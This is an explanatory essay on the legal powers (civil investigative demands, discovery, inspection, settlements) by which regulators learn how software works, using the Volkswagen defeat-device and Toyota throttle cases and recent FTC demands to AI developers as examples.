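# Enforcement actions as a source of technical knowledge about deployed AI

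## By what legal means can a regulator learn how a system works?

An enforcement action is an investigation, lawsuit or settlement by which a public authority applies the law to a particular company. Authorities bring such actions to stop unlawful conduct, compensate the people it harmed and discourage other companies from copying it. To prove that a company's software broke the law, an agency has to find out what the software did, and it can force the company to provide documents, data, code and testimony. Governments have learned in this way how engine software, search engines, pricing algorithms and facial recognition systems work. More recently they have used the same powers on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Whether such cases can give a government a lasting understanding of AI depends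 first on what information the law lets it obtain.

The power to compel disclosure matters because the maker of a system starts with far more information than the regulator. The maker has the code, the training data, the usage logs, the test results and the engineers who remember why they made each choice. The regulator starts with only the finished product, which it can try like any customer, and whatever the maker has published, so it may not know enough to ask the right questions.

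A regulator lacks four kinds of information about a system, and legal instruments do not reach all of them equally well. The first is design, or how the maker built the system. For a chatbot, this includes the data, the training methods and the filters around the model. The second is behaviour in use, or what the system does with real people. An outsider can sample this behaviour, but only the company holds the logs of millions of conversations. The third is failures, the cases where the system did something its maker did not intend, which leave traces in incident reports and complaint files. The fourth is what the company knew about the other three, and when. Outside testing cannot reveal that a product team read a worrying test result in March and launched in April, so an investigator needs the team's emails or sworn testimony to find out.

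### Letters and compulsory demands

A case often begins with a letter asking the company questions. Any authority can send one without meeting a legal threshold, because the company is free to decline. The company shares only what it chooses to, such as policies, a general description of the system, and perhaps a briefing from its engineers. Companies have some reason to cooperate, since a helpful reply may head off a formal demand and lets them choose how to present the facts. But a letter is a poor way to learn about a failure that the company would rather keep quiet.

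An investigative subpoena is a compulsory demand for documents or testimony that an authority can issue before any lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, uses a type called a civil investigative demand (CID). Under the U.S. Code, a CID can require the recipient to produce documents, submit "tangible things", file written reports, answer questions in writing and testify under oath. Written questions are important for technical subjects because they can make a company explain things it has never documented, such as how a filter decides what to block or which version of a model was running in a given week, whereas a request for documents reaches only existing records. Someone with knowledge of the facts must also swear that the company has handed over everything the demand covers.

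The FTC can issue a CID when it has "reason to believe" that the recipient may hold information relevant to a possible violation, even if it has no reason to believe that the recipient broke the law. It can therefore send demands to third parties, such as a contractor that tested a model or a cloud company that hosted it. Each demand must name the conduct under investigation and the legal provision that applies to it, and must describe each class of documents clearly enough for the recipient to identify them.

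On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic that each ran to more than 50 pages, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* for the news site Axios. According to Curi, the demands asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to compel top executives to testify and later to send demands to third-party AI organizations. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC asks for both incident records and marketing because, to show deception under the law it enforces, it has to compare what a company told the public with what the company knew. Its demands therefore lean toward failures and internal knowledge, and cover design only as far as it helps explain them.

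### The Morton Salt test

US courts judge agency demands for information leniently. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950). The FTC had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and a federal court of appeals had backed the order with its own decree. The producers filed the compliance reports that the decree required. A little over four years later, in September 1947, the FTC demanded new and far more detailed reports, including price lists and the freight rates behind delivered prices, although it had no evidence of a violation. Two companies refused and called the demand a fishing expedition. Justice Robert Jackson assumed for the sake of argument that they were right, but still upheld the demand.

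Jackson reasoned that courts and agencies do different jobs. A court decides disputes, so it should not go looking for evidence until someone shows that the evidence bears on one, whereas an agency has a duty to see that companies obey the law. Jackson compared the agency's power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion, or simply to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. Even "official curiosity" would be reason enough. A demand is valid if the inquiry lies within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. An agency can meet all three conditions by careful drafting, before it knows anything about the company, which makes the rule very favourable to a regulator facing a technology it does not yet understand.

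The FTC's power to demand reports has limits, though Jackson declined to define them. One of the salt companies warned that if the FTC could demand any "report" it liked, it could make car manufacturers file automobiles. Jackson replied that the power would stop considerably short of that. A trained AI model, unlike a car, is a set of computer files, and in 1994 Congress let the FTC demand tangible things as well as documents. The agency could probably obtain source code under the statute's general wording. It is much less clear that it could obtain a working copy of a frontier model, because the statute's definition of documents dates from 1980 and mentions nothing similar. The statute also does not expressly require companies to run new experiments for the agency, so a civil investigative demand (CID) is better suited to collecting what a company already knows than to answering a question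 it never studied.

A company can resist an FTC demand by asking the agency to modify it or set it aside, within 20 days or before the deadline for compliance, whichever comes first. This pauses the deadline for the disputed parts, but the company must still comply with the rest. Under *Morton Salt*, courts may refuse to consider a company's claim that a demand is excessive if the company never asked the agency to narrow it. The company can also refuse outright. The FTC then has to ask a federal district court to enforce the demand. The company can appeal the court's order, and it can be punished for contempt only if it disobeys that order. Because the test is so lenient, delaying and negotiating over scope probably protect companies better than disputing the agency's power. A witness can decline to answer questions about legally privileged matters, such as confidential advice from a lawyer.

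State attorneys general, the chief law officers of the US states, can issue their own CIDs under state consumer protection and antitrust laws. According to *Supreme Court’s First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options*, a note by the law firm Sidley, a recipient ordinarily negotiates with the issuing office, objects to burden and relevance, and if necessary asks a state court to quash the demand. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court opened another route for some recipients. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded 28 categories of documents, including donors' names, from First Choice, a religious nonprofit that offers pregnancy counselling. The Court held unanimously that First Choice could challenge the demand in federal court before any state court had ordered it to comply, because the demand alone could scare donors away and so injure the group's freedom of association.

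The ruling does little to help an AI developer keep its incident logs from a regulator. It rests on donors' First Amendment right of association, which is hard to apply to a safety test. A trade association whose members include AI companies might have a stronger claim, since Sidley suggests that the reasoning could extend to demands for member identities and internal advocacy strategies. Federal agencies also face constitutional challenges. In May 2026, a federal court found that an FTC investigation of a transgender health nonprofit violated the First Amendment, Techdirt reported.

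### The FTC's resolution on AI

Besides a reason, an FTC civil investigative demand needs the signature of a commissioner acting under a resolution of the full Commission. Congress barred the FTC from delegating the signature. Staff therefore normally ask the Commission for a resolution in each new matter, according to National Law Review's *AI Enforcement Update*. An "omnibus" resolution removes that step by authorizing compulsory demands for a whole subject in advance.

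On November 21, 2023, the FTC announced a resolution authorizing civil investigative demands (CIDs) in AI investigations. It lasts ten years and covers nonpublic investigations of products and services that use AI, that a company claims to have produced with AI, or that claim to detect AI-made content. Staff can prepare a demand without a new commission vote, but one commissioner must still sign it, so lawyers overstate slightly when they say, as they often do, that staff can issue demands on their own. The resolution makes demands faster to issue, and a commissioner who opposes an investigation loses the chance to vote on its demands at the outset. The FTC could already investigate AI companies without the resolution, and had sent OpenAI a wide-ranging CID earlier in 2023.

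Omnibus resolutions were controversial before the FTC passed one on AI. In *Chairwoman Khan Driving the Omnibus*, Gordon and Megaris (2021) counted 15 that the FTC's Democratic majority had passed within months of Lina Khan's arrival as chair. They called blanket authorizations "old hat" at the agency but still contentious, because they reduce the Commission's control over its staff. According to Mondaq, one batch of eight passed 3–2 and included a resolution on algorithmic and biometric bias. The AI resolution passed 3–0, but both Republican seats were empty, so the vote is weak evidence of bipartisan agreement.

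The 2023 resolution on compulsory demands runs until November 2033, and the Commission does not appear to have withdrawn it, though there were reasons to expect that it might. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and to seek changes to any that unduly burden AI innovation, as the law firm Mintz (2026) recounts. In January 2026 the director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules, which National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026) interpreted as a broader retreat. But the resolution is neither an order against a company nor a rule, and Proskauer (2026), another law firm, found by the middle of that year that the FTC was keeping some of the previous era's initiatives and dropping others. The FTC needed a resolution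 to issue its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, but Curi does not identify which one. The demands therefore show that the FTC is using the power, but not whether it relied on the 2023 resolution.

### Discovery and inspection

Once the FTC starts formal proceedings, it gathers evidence through discovery instead of civil investigative demands. Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents, data and testimony. Any party can use it, including a federal agency, a state attorney general, a private plaintiff and the company itself, which can demand the government's files.

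Reaching discovery is harder than issuing a subpoena. The plaintiff must first file a complaint with enough factual detail to survive a motion to dismiss, and this requirement can defeat a plaintiff when the defendant holds all the facts. The Supreme Court raised the required level of detail in *Twombly* and *Iqbal*. *Discovery as Regulation* (Zambrano, 2020) traces this and other restrictive doctrines to judges' worry about the cost of discovery. An agency that has already investigated by civil investigative demand is in a much better position, since it can build its complaint from the documents it holds.

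Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets parties obtain unprivileged material that is relevant to any party's claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". *Discovery and the Social Benefits of Private Litigation* (Stancil, 2018) describes how amendments in 2015 moved the proportionality requirement to its present place and removed older language about material reasonably likely to lead to admissible evidence. A judge can now more easily reject a plaintiff's request because it costs too much for what it might show.

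In a lawsuit, relevance is also limited by the claims in the complaint, whereas an agency investigating under *Morton Salt* can choose its own subject. If a regulator sues a developer for misleading parents about a chatbot's safety for children, records of how the company tested the chatbot with teenagers are plainly relevant. Records of how well the same model can break into computer networks are probably out of reach.

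Within those limits, discovery is thorough. Lawyers can question engineers and managers at length in depositions, which are sessions of sworn testimony that the parties run without a judge present. They can also trace a decision through drafts and chat messages. This process tends to reveal what the company knew, and it lets lawyers check a technical account with the people who did the work.

The federal rules also let a party inspect, test and sample an opponent's electronic records and physical things. In a software case, this usually means an outside expert reads source code, queries a database or runs the system on chosen inputs. Inspection is the best of these methods for learning about design and for finding behaviour that nobody at the company had noticed, because it gives the investigator access to the system itself rather than the company's account of it in documents and depositions.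 Companies resist inspection by citing trade secrets, security and cost, and by offering something more limited, such as a summary, a sample of the data or a supervised session on an offline computer.

Judges often settle these disputes with a protective order, which limits who may see material from a lawsuit and what they may do with it. As a result, only a few people learn how the system works. An expert who has spent weeks studying a company's code may understand it better than anyone in government, but may be a private consultant whom the order bars from discussing it with other regulators.

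### Trial records and settlements

A trial puts part of this material before the public. Witnesses testify in open court under cross-examination, the parties file exhibits, and in a case without a jury the judge writes findings of fact that explain how the system works in language a non-specialist can follow. A company can ask the court to seal sensitive exhibits or close the courtroom for some testimony. More often, it can avoid a trial. Zambrano describes how the US system has drifted since 1938 from trials toward settlements and rulings on paper, partly because broad discovery shows both sides the strength of their cases. That makes settling easier and a public record less likely.

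Parties usually settle through a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as an order so that it can punish a breach. An agency's own version is called a consent order. Both require the two sides to agree, and a decree also requires a judge's approval. The company's best chance to limit what the government will learn is therefore during drafting, when it can offer a payment or a promise in exchange for lighter reporting.

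Settlements and court judgments can let a regulator follow a system as it changes, which discovery cannot do. This matters for products that are updated every few weeks. A settlement may require the company to file regular compliance reports or to admit an independent monitor, an outside person or firm that checks, usually at the company's expense, whether it keeps its promises. Some antitrust judgments set up a technical committee, a panel of experts that examines the company's systems and helps enforce the judgment. Model deletion, by contrast, can prevent a regulator from learning about a system. This remedy makes a company destroy models it built on unlawfully obtained data, so a regulator that has not already studied a model loses the chance.

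*Morton Salt* bears on this stage too, since the salt companies were already under a decree and had filed every report it required. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the FTC could demand more under section 6 of its founding statute without going back to the court that had issued the decree. Otherwise, Jackson reasoned, the agency would have to rely on the companies' honour unless evidence of a violation happened to reach it. The reporting terms of an FTC order are therefore a minimum. Section 6 also authorises the 6(b) study, in which the FTC makes companies answer questions about their business without accusing them of anything. The European Commission has a comparable tool for general-purpose AI models, the request for information under the EU AI Act.

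An agency can set aside its own orders, so a company's duty to report under one may end after a change of administration. In 2024 the FTC reached a consent order with Rytr, an AI writing assistant, over a service that allegedly helped users write false product reviews. The FTC reopened the order and set it aside in December 2025. Mintz notes that the FTC rarely does this unless the company has asked for it, and that this was the agency's first action under the AI Action Plan's instruction to review old orders.

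### Information as a product of litigation

Some legal scholars treat information as one of the main things that litigation produces, rather than only as a means to winning a case. Zambrano gives the fullest version of this argument as it applies to discovery. It begins with a choice the US Congress has made many times, between creating an agency to enforce a law and letting injured people sue. In several important fields, Congress has relied heavily on private suits. Private plaintiffs bring 98 percent of the cases under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, and they brought about 90 percent of federal antitrust filings between 1975 and 2012. The Department of Labor investigates fewer than 1 percent of the employers covered by the federal wage and hours law each year.

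Like regulators, these plaintiffs need evidence that the other side holds. Employers seldom write down that they rejected someone for her race, and cartels go to great lengths to hide. A law that depends on private enforcement would have almost no effect if plaintiffs could not obtain company records. Zambrano points to France, where robust laws against discrimination go largely unenforced because plaintiffs cannot compel employers to hand over proof. Congress gave agencies such as the FTC subpoena power so that they could do their work, and on this view discovery gives private plaintiffs the same power.

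Discovery therefore also affects companies that nobody has sued. Firms that expect it change how they run internal investigations and organize their operations, and regulators can use what it uncovers when they write new rules. Zambrano would have courts compare the cost of discovery with what an agency would have spent, and achieved, by investigating the same conduct, rather than with the sum of money in dispute, as they tend to do now.

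Zambrano limits the theory to cases where Congress deliberately chose private enforcement, and doubts that it has the same legitimacy for mass torts (large groups of injury claims) or for claims under state law. Someone who blames a chatbot for an injury will usually sue under state law, where Zambrano's argument is weaker. The analogy with subpoena power also works better for enforcing the law than for informing the government. A CID puts documents in a government office, whereas private discovery puts them in a law firm's files, often under a protective order, and a regulator learns of them only if they surface at trial or someone persuades a judge to release them.

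Wendy Wagner, a law professor, has studied lawsuits over dangerous products. Wagner (2006), in *When All Else Fails*, argues that expert agencies cannot ensure product safety where manufacturers conceal the information needed to judge it. This is a reply to critics of "regulation by litigation", who hold that agencies do the job better than courts. An agency that depends on the manufacturer for its facts cannot account for facts it never receives. An injured person with a lawyer has a motive to seek those facts and the legal means to do so, and sometimes only a lawsuit works. Wagner (2005), in *Stubborn Information Problems & the Regulatory Benefits of Gun Litigation*, took a similar approach to suits against gun makers. The Center for Progressive Reform, a US think tank that favours regulation, concludes that injury suits can uncover new information that prompts safety rules. It cites an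 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* which found that official action on drug labels often trails the available evidence by several years.

Wagner's mechanism depends on a manufacturer knowing something and hiding it. If an AI company does this, discovery should work about as well as it would against a drug maker. But if the developer does not understand why its model misbehaves, the plaintiff will find only the engineers' guesses in its files, and learning more will require testing the model.

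### Has anyone measured the benefit?

Stancil agrees that discovery is often the main way in which certain kinds of wrongdoing come to light, and that lawmakers may reasonably use private suits to pursue public goals. But he objects to concluding from this that broad discovery is worth its cost. To justify that conclusion, someone would have to define and quantify the social goal, measure how the present rules and any alternative affect it, and weigh the result against everything else society could do with the money. Stancil thinks that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible, because the benefits are "extraordinarily difficult to measure". Some discovery exposes valuable facts, but this does not show that more of it would be better. By the same reasoning, he argues, those who want to cut discovery back cannot show that they have found the right level either.

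He adds that the legal system relies on private plaintiffs to serve the public, but they will seek whatever helps their own case, and the amount of discovery they want will match what is best for society only by accident. A plaintiff who finds a damning email may settle at once for a good price and never learn how the defendant's system worked.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) are more critical of product liability as a whole. They calculate that, on average, legal expenses exceed a dollar for every dollar an accident victim receives through the courts, and they judge that product liability is often not worth having. Their argument is not specifically about discovery, and they think it is strongest for products where market forces and regulation already do much to make products safe. Wagner's cases are those where regulators lack the facts they need to regulate well, so the two positions conflict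 less than they seem to.

Zambrano's benchmark, published two years after Stancil's article, changes the terms of the dispute but does not settle it, because comparing a lawsuit with an agency investigation still requires an estimate of what each achieved. Part of Stancil's critique is weaker when the plaintiff is a government, which is at least supposed to act for the public. But an agency's trial lawyers also want to win, and once they can prove a violation they have little reason to spend another year finding out how the rest of the system works. Even if someone estimated the general social value of discovery, the estimate would not show how much a regulator had learned about a technology. Finding that out requires comparing what investigators knew before and after they used these powers in individual cases.

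## What did investigators learn from the Volkswagen and Toyota software cases?

Car software allows such a comparison because a criminal plea in one case gave dates for what the company and its regulators each knew. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen and its sister brands sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that weakened the pollution controls on the road and restored them during official tests. US regulations call this a defeat device, defined as a control that "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions a driver can expect in normal use, with narrow exceptions such as starting the engine or protecting it from damage.

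Regulators were entitled to know about the software from the start. A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model in the United States, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own. Applicants had to describe and justify every feature that adjusts the emission controls in response to temperature, speed or any other reading. Volkswagen admitted in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of January 2017 that its employees had briefed both agencies on the engines in detail without mentioning the defeat device.

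The agencies checked these applications with a laboratory test in which the car runs on a dynamometer, a set of rollers, through a published schedule of speeds. Publishing the schedule makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also lets a manufacturer program a car to recognize the test. Carmakers had exploited known test conditions before. *How They Did It*, a 2017 analysis of engine software by Contag, Li and colleagues, recounts that General Motors paid an $11 million fine over Cadillacs built from 1991 to 1995. Official tests at the time ran with the air conditioning off. The cars' software changed the fuel mixture whenever the driver turned it on, which pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit.

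### A gap between the laboratory and the road

The Volkswagen discovery began outside government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (2016), the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, was looking into reports that some European-made diesels passed their tests but emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to test European diesels sold in the United States. The university team had proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). One team member later said that luck played a major part in the discovery (Thiruvengadam, 2019).

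Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, scanned three cars for fault codes and found none. They then put a portable measuring system in each car and drove it over five routes in California that covered highways, city streets and mountain roads. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State.

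The first car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and the second 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. The third was a BMW, and the Congressional Research Service took its results to suggest that a diesel could meet the US limit if its maker wanted it to.

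The team also had the two Volkswagens tested on the dynamometer at CARB's laboratory in El Monte, where both emitted well under the limit. The gap was odd in direction as well as size, because engines usually emit more nitrogen oxides when they start cold, as in the official test, and the road tests began with warm engines. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalizing from three cars. They speculated about the chemistry behind part of the excess, but they could not tell from emissions data that anyone had programmed the difference.

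### False explanations and a withheld certificate

Some Volkswagen employees had the results by March 2014. CARB, working with EPA, began asking the company for the cause and running more tests of its own, and its questions became more specific over time. Volkswagen engineers formed a task force to answer its questions. In April they gave a supervisor a presentation that included the possible fine per car if regulators found the device. Several supervisors then decided to hide the device while appearing to cooperate.

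This worked for more than a year. Volkswagen offered software and hardware fixes, and in October 2014 its employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical issues explained the gap. In about 2014 the company also told regulators that one of the supposed fixes, a software update, would improve the cars. Its employees knew that the update also used the angle of the steering wheel to recognize a test more reliably.

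Then the regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On August 18, 2015, supervisors approved a script for keeping the secret at a meeting with CARB the next day, hoping to get the new cars approved. One employee disobeyed and told CARB that some of the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. On September 3, a supervisor admitted to both agencies that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device. EPA issued its notice of violation on September 18, and the two agencies said in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* that they had opened investigations.

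The formal enforcement action therefore came after the regulators had learned of the device. The pressure on Volkswagen came from the agencies' power to refuse a certificate, which a regulator can use without proving a violation or going to court. Delay had done Volkswagen little harm until then, but now it meant the company had cars it could not sell. The task force's estimate of the fines, by contrast, had given supervisors a reason to keep quiet. The disclosure also depended on one employee's decision to speak, and nobody can say how much longer the supervisors' script would have concealed the device otherwise.

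### How the software recognized a test

Regulators learned from the admission that a defeat device existed, but the best public account of how it worked came from academics with no legal powers. Contag and colleagues studied the engine control unit, the small computer that runs the engine. The supplier Bosch built the unit and wrote its software, and carmakers adapted it to each model by setting constants. The team worked from Bosch documentation that car enthusiasts trade online, and from firmware, the software stored in the unit. Much of the firmware came from a portal that Volkswagen runs for repair shops.

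In the firmware a single on/off signal, which the Bosch documents call the "acoustic condition", represented whether a test was under way. It worked as follows. When the engine started, the software checked that the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil and the air pressure lay within set ranges, which they nearly always did. If so, it assumed a test and kept the emission controls fully on. It then recorded how much time had passed and how far the car had gone. An official schedule fixes the car's speed at every second, so it also fixes the distance the car has covered, *d*, at each time *t*. For each schedule the firmware held a lower and an upper curve, and it compared the car's position with them:

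*d*<sub>lower</sub>(*t*) ≤ *d* ≤ *d*<sub>upper</sub>(*t*)

A car that left this band could not be following that schedule. Once the car had left the bands for all the stored schedules, the software switched to road mode. In ordinary traffic a car eventually leaves every band, but a car driven to a schedule on a dynamometer stays within that schedule's band until the test ends.

With this design, a mistake makes the car run clean on the road for longer than necessary, but doesn't expose the cheat by making it run dirty in a test. However, Volkswagen had not built the cars to run for long in test mode. When hardware began to fail in customers' cars in 2012, company engineers suspected that the extra load test mode put on the exhaust system was responsible. They changed the software to start the cars in road mode and switch to test mode only on recognizing a test. They also added the steering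 check, since nobody turns the wheel on a dynamometer. Contag and colleagues found this check in firmware dated December 2014, when CARB was already investigating. In their reconstruction, holding the wheel more than 20 degrees off centre for about a second ruled out a test.

In road mode, the software changed the fuel injection and exhaust recirculation. Recirculating exhaust lowers nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the particle filter. New York's attorney general alleged that in normal use the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles, instead of the 120,000 the rules required. Audi's larger 3.0-litre engines injected less of the urea solution that removes nitrogen oxides, because a bigger tank would have taken up luggage space.

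To find out how widespread the device was, Contag and colleagues wrote a program, CurveDiff, that searches firmware for paired curves of this kind and compares them with the official schedules. They ran it on 963 firmware images and completed the analysis of 924. It found a potential defeat device in 406, and in 333 of those at least one schedule was active. The images are versions of software, many of them for the same model, so these counts do not measure the share of cars with a defeat device. The analysis took under two minutes per image on average, so a small team with the right skills could check a manufacturer's range far faster than a laboratory could with dynamometers.

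CurveDiff finds only defeat devices built the way Volkswagen's was. Contag and colleagues had to identify a simpler one by hand in the Fiat 500X. Its software cleaned the catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, roughly the length of a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a bench test, which might have been literally true, since a timer does not detect a test. They also reported strong evidence that Bosch had created both devices and that the carmakers had switched them on, which matters for a regulator deciding whom to question.

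A regulator would have found this much harder before 2014. The repair portal held official firmware, and a government laboratory could have hired people able to read it, but they would have been looking for an unknown trick in an engine computer that nobody suspected. The team knew what to look for because it built on earlier work by Felix Domke, a co-author who had examined one Volkswagen model after the scandal broke.

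### What the prosecution and the settlement added

The criminal investigation established who had ordered the device, and when. According to the facts Volkswagen accepted in its plea, supervisors realized in about 2006 that they could not design a diesel that would both meet the stricter US limits due in 2007 and sell well. Engineers borrowed from Audi the idea of software that could recognize an emissions test. That autumn some of them took their objections to the head of engine development, who decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 two supervisors told engineers to destroy a document that explained the device.

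Little of this came from formal discovery. The United States filed its civil complaint in January 2016, and the parties reached a $14.7 billion partial settlement by the end of June. The detailed history depended on Volkswagen's cooperation with prosecutors, which included collecting documents in several countries and interviewing hundreds of witnesses. As the company prepared to confess, an in-house lawyer made comments that several employees took as advice to delete documents. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of them, many of which Volkswagen later recovered. The parties negotiated the resulting account and stated that it leaves out some of what they knew. It mostly records decisions, with only a few paragraphs on how the software worked.

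Regulators probably learned more about the engineering from reviewing the repairs. Volkswagen had to propose a modification for each generation of engine, and the agencies had to decide whether it would work. CARB's *Volkswagen Information & Document Archive* lists recall plans rejected in January 2016 for the 2.0-litre cars and in July 2016 for the 3.0-litre cars. The first modification was approved in January 2017, and the last for the 2.0-litre engines that July. To reject a plan, CARB's engineers had to understand the emission controls well enough to see what was wrong with it.

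The plea also required an independent monitor for three years, and Volkswagen retained Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general. He had access to documents, facilities and staff, and had to report any defeat device still in use. But his mandate concerned the company's compliance program. It did not require a separate investigation of past conduct, and it allowed him to rely on Volkswagen's own audits and tests. His reports went to the company's board and to prosecutors, and he certified the program in September 2020. This kind of monitorship gives the government useful information about how a company supervises its engineers, but little that an emissions laboratory could use.

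### Testing after 2015

The most lasting change was in how regulators test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that on September 25, 2015, a week after its notice to Volkswagen, the agency announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks. It began testing all 2015 and 2016 light-duty diesel models. The same day, CARB wrote to manufacturers that it would supplement the standard test cycles with new screening cycles, which manufacturers could not program a car to recognize without having seen them.

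The new test cycles produced results within six weeks. In January 2015 CARB had held back approval of Volkswagen's 3.0-litre diesels until Audi confirmed that they did not share the smaller engine's problem. Audi employees falsely gave that assurance on March 24, and CARB approved the cars the next day. In November, CARB (2015) informed the company that an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg had shown the same behaviour on the new cycles, and that EPA and Environment Canada had obtained matching results in their own tests. Volkswagen denied the charge that day. On November 19 Audi admitted that the cars had three undisclosed software features and conceded that one was a defeat device. In July 2016 it conceded that parts of a second feature were also defeat devices.

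Before the scandal, European rules applied emission limits only when a car was new and, unlike US rules, did not provide for surveillance of cars in use. ICCT (2014), which pooled data on 15 diesel cars over 97 trips, described a European Commission working group that was already preparing a road test for approving new models. The scandal added political pressure to this plan. The European Union made the test compulsory for new car types from September 2017 and required manufacturers to document software that changes the emission controls. Since 2020 the Commission has also been able to test cars itself and fine their makers.

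The new screening methods did much to expose the later Fiat Chrysler case in the United States. In January 2017, EPA accused the company of hiding at least eight software features in about 104,000 Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 pickups, and said its expanded testing had revealed the excess emissions. West Virginia University was involved again. In *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, Besch, Chalagalla and Carder tested five of these vehicles both on the dynamometer and on the road. A US subsidiary of the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2022.

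The case of Cummins, an American engine maker, is less clear. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.675 billion civil penalty, the largest under the Clean Air Act, over engines in hundreds of thousands of Ram pickups. Cummins had told investors in 2019 that it was reviewing its certification process after conversations with EPA and CARB about that year's trucks. This suggests that officials were asking closer questions at the approval stage, perhaps because they had learned from Volkswagen what to ask. But the oldest of the trucks were from the 2013 model year, so the new methods had missed them for several years.

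Researchers outside government also kept finding defeat devices. Köhl reported in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) that monitoring an Audi A7 had pointed to one, which Audi then confirmed.

### Toyota: two readings of the same code

Experts examined Toyota's software far more closely than anyone had examined Volkswagen's before the admission, but Toyota's case went differently. Drivers had complained for years that their Toyotas accelerated on their own. After a 2009 crash near San Diego killed four people, the company recalled millions of cars for floor mats that could trap the accelerator pedal and for pedals that stuck. Some engineers and members of Congress suspected the electronic throttle, which uses software instead of a cable to connect the pedal to the engine. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator,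 lacked the expertise to settle the question and asked NASA for help in 2010.

NASA's engineers worked for about ten months, concentrating on the 2005 Camry. Toyota gave them access to more than 280,000 lines of source code, which they searched with automated analysis tools. They also tested hardware and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. The government released their report in February 2011. They had found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle wide enough to explain the dangerous high-speed incidents, but they wrote that the lack of proof did not mean such a failure could not happen. The US transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, left out that reservation when he announced that there was no electronic cause.

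Lawsuits gave a second group of experts access to the code. *Bookout v. Toyota* arose from a 2007 crash in Oklahoma, in which Jean Bookout lost control of a 2005 Camry. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer, testified for the plaintiffs in October 2013 after studying Toyota's code with a team for about 18 months. They worked in a guarded room in Maryland under strict confidentiality rules and could run parts of the software in a simulator.

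Barr testified that a single-bit memory error could stop one of the tasks running on the main processor. That task calculated the throttle angle and also handled several safety functions meant to catch faults, so its failure could leave the throttle open with some protections disabled. Barr also disputed facts on which NASA had relied. NASA understood that the processor's working memory could correct its own errors, but Barr testified that in the 2005 Camry it could not. Toyota had reported that use of one critical region of memory peaked at 41 percent. Barr calculated 94 percent, without counting some functions that could push it higher. If Barr was right on these points, NASA had ruled out some failures based on wrong information.

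The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. The company settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. People still disagree about what the case proved. Barr showed one way the car could have accelerated by itself, and demonstrated it in test vehicles by deliberately corrupting memory. Toyota objected that nobody had shown the fault arising without such interference, let alone in Bookout's car. Restarting the car can erase all trace of such a failure, so the evidence Toyota asked for may not have existed. A civil jury only has to find a cause more likely than not, and this jury also heard evidence beyond the code, including a long skid mark that suggested Bookout had tried to stop.

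NASA and Barr contradicted each other less than the headlines suggested. Both accepted that a fault was conceivable, but they disagreed about how well the design guarded against it. Barr's evidence about the design was stronger, because his team had nearly twice as long to investigate and could correct Toyota's account of its own hardware. NASA's conclusion is the better guide to how often such a fault caused real accidents, because NASA could compare the code with complaints and warranty records. Its conclusion cannot rule out rare cases, however.

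The second review was of little use to the regulator. Barr's report, several hundred pages long, stayed under a protective order, and the public got only the trial testimony and slides. NHTSA did not order a recall of the throttle software. In 2014 the Justice Department made Toyota pay $1.2 billion on a charge of misleading the public about floor mats and sticking pedals, so the settlement required no finding about the code.

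### When a case teaches the regulator something

Investigators reached a clearer answer about Volkswagen than about Toyota because they could measure emissions against a legal limit. Anyone with a portable measuring system could repeat the university's test and get a similar result. Access to source code does not explain the difference, since EPA and CARB learned of the Volkswagen device without reading the code, while experts still disagreed about Toyota's software after NASA's engineers had read it for NHTSA. Nobody could make a Toyota accelerate by itself on demand, and no law set a standard for judging the design of throttle software. Experts therefore had to argue about what might happen, and a court could reach a verdict on their arguments without producing knowledge that a regulator could use.

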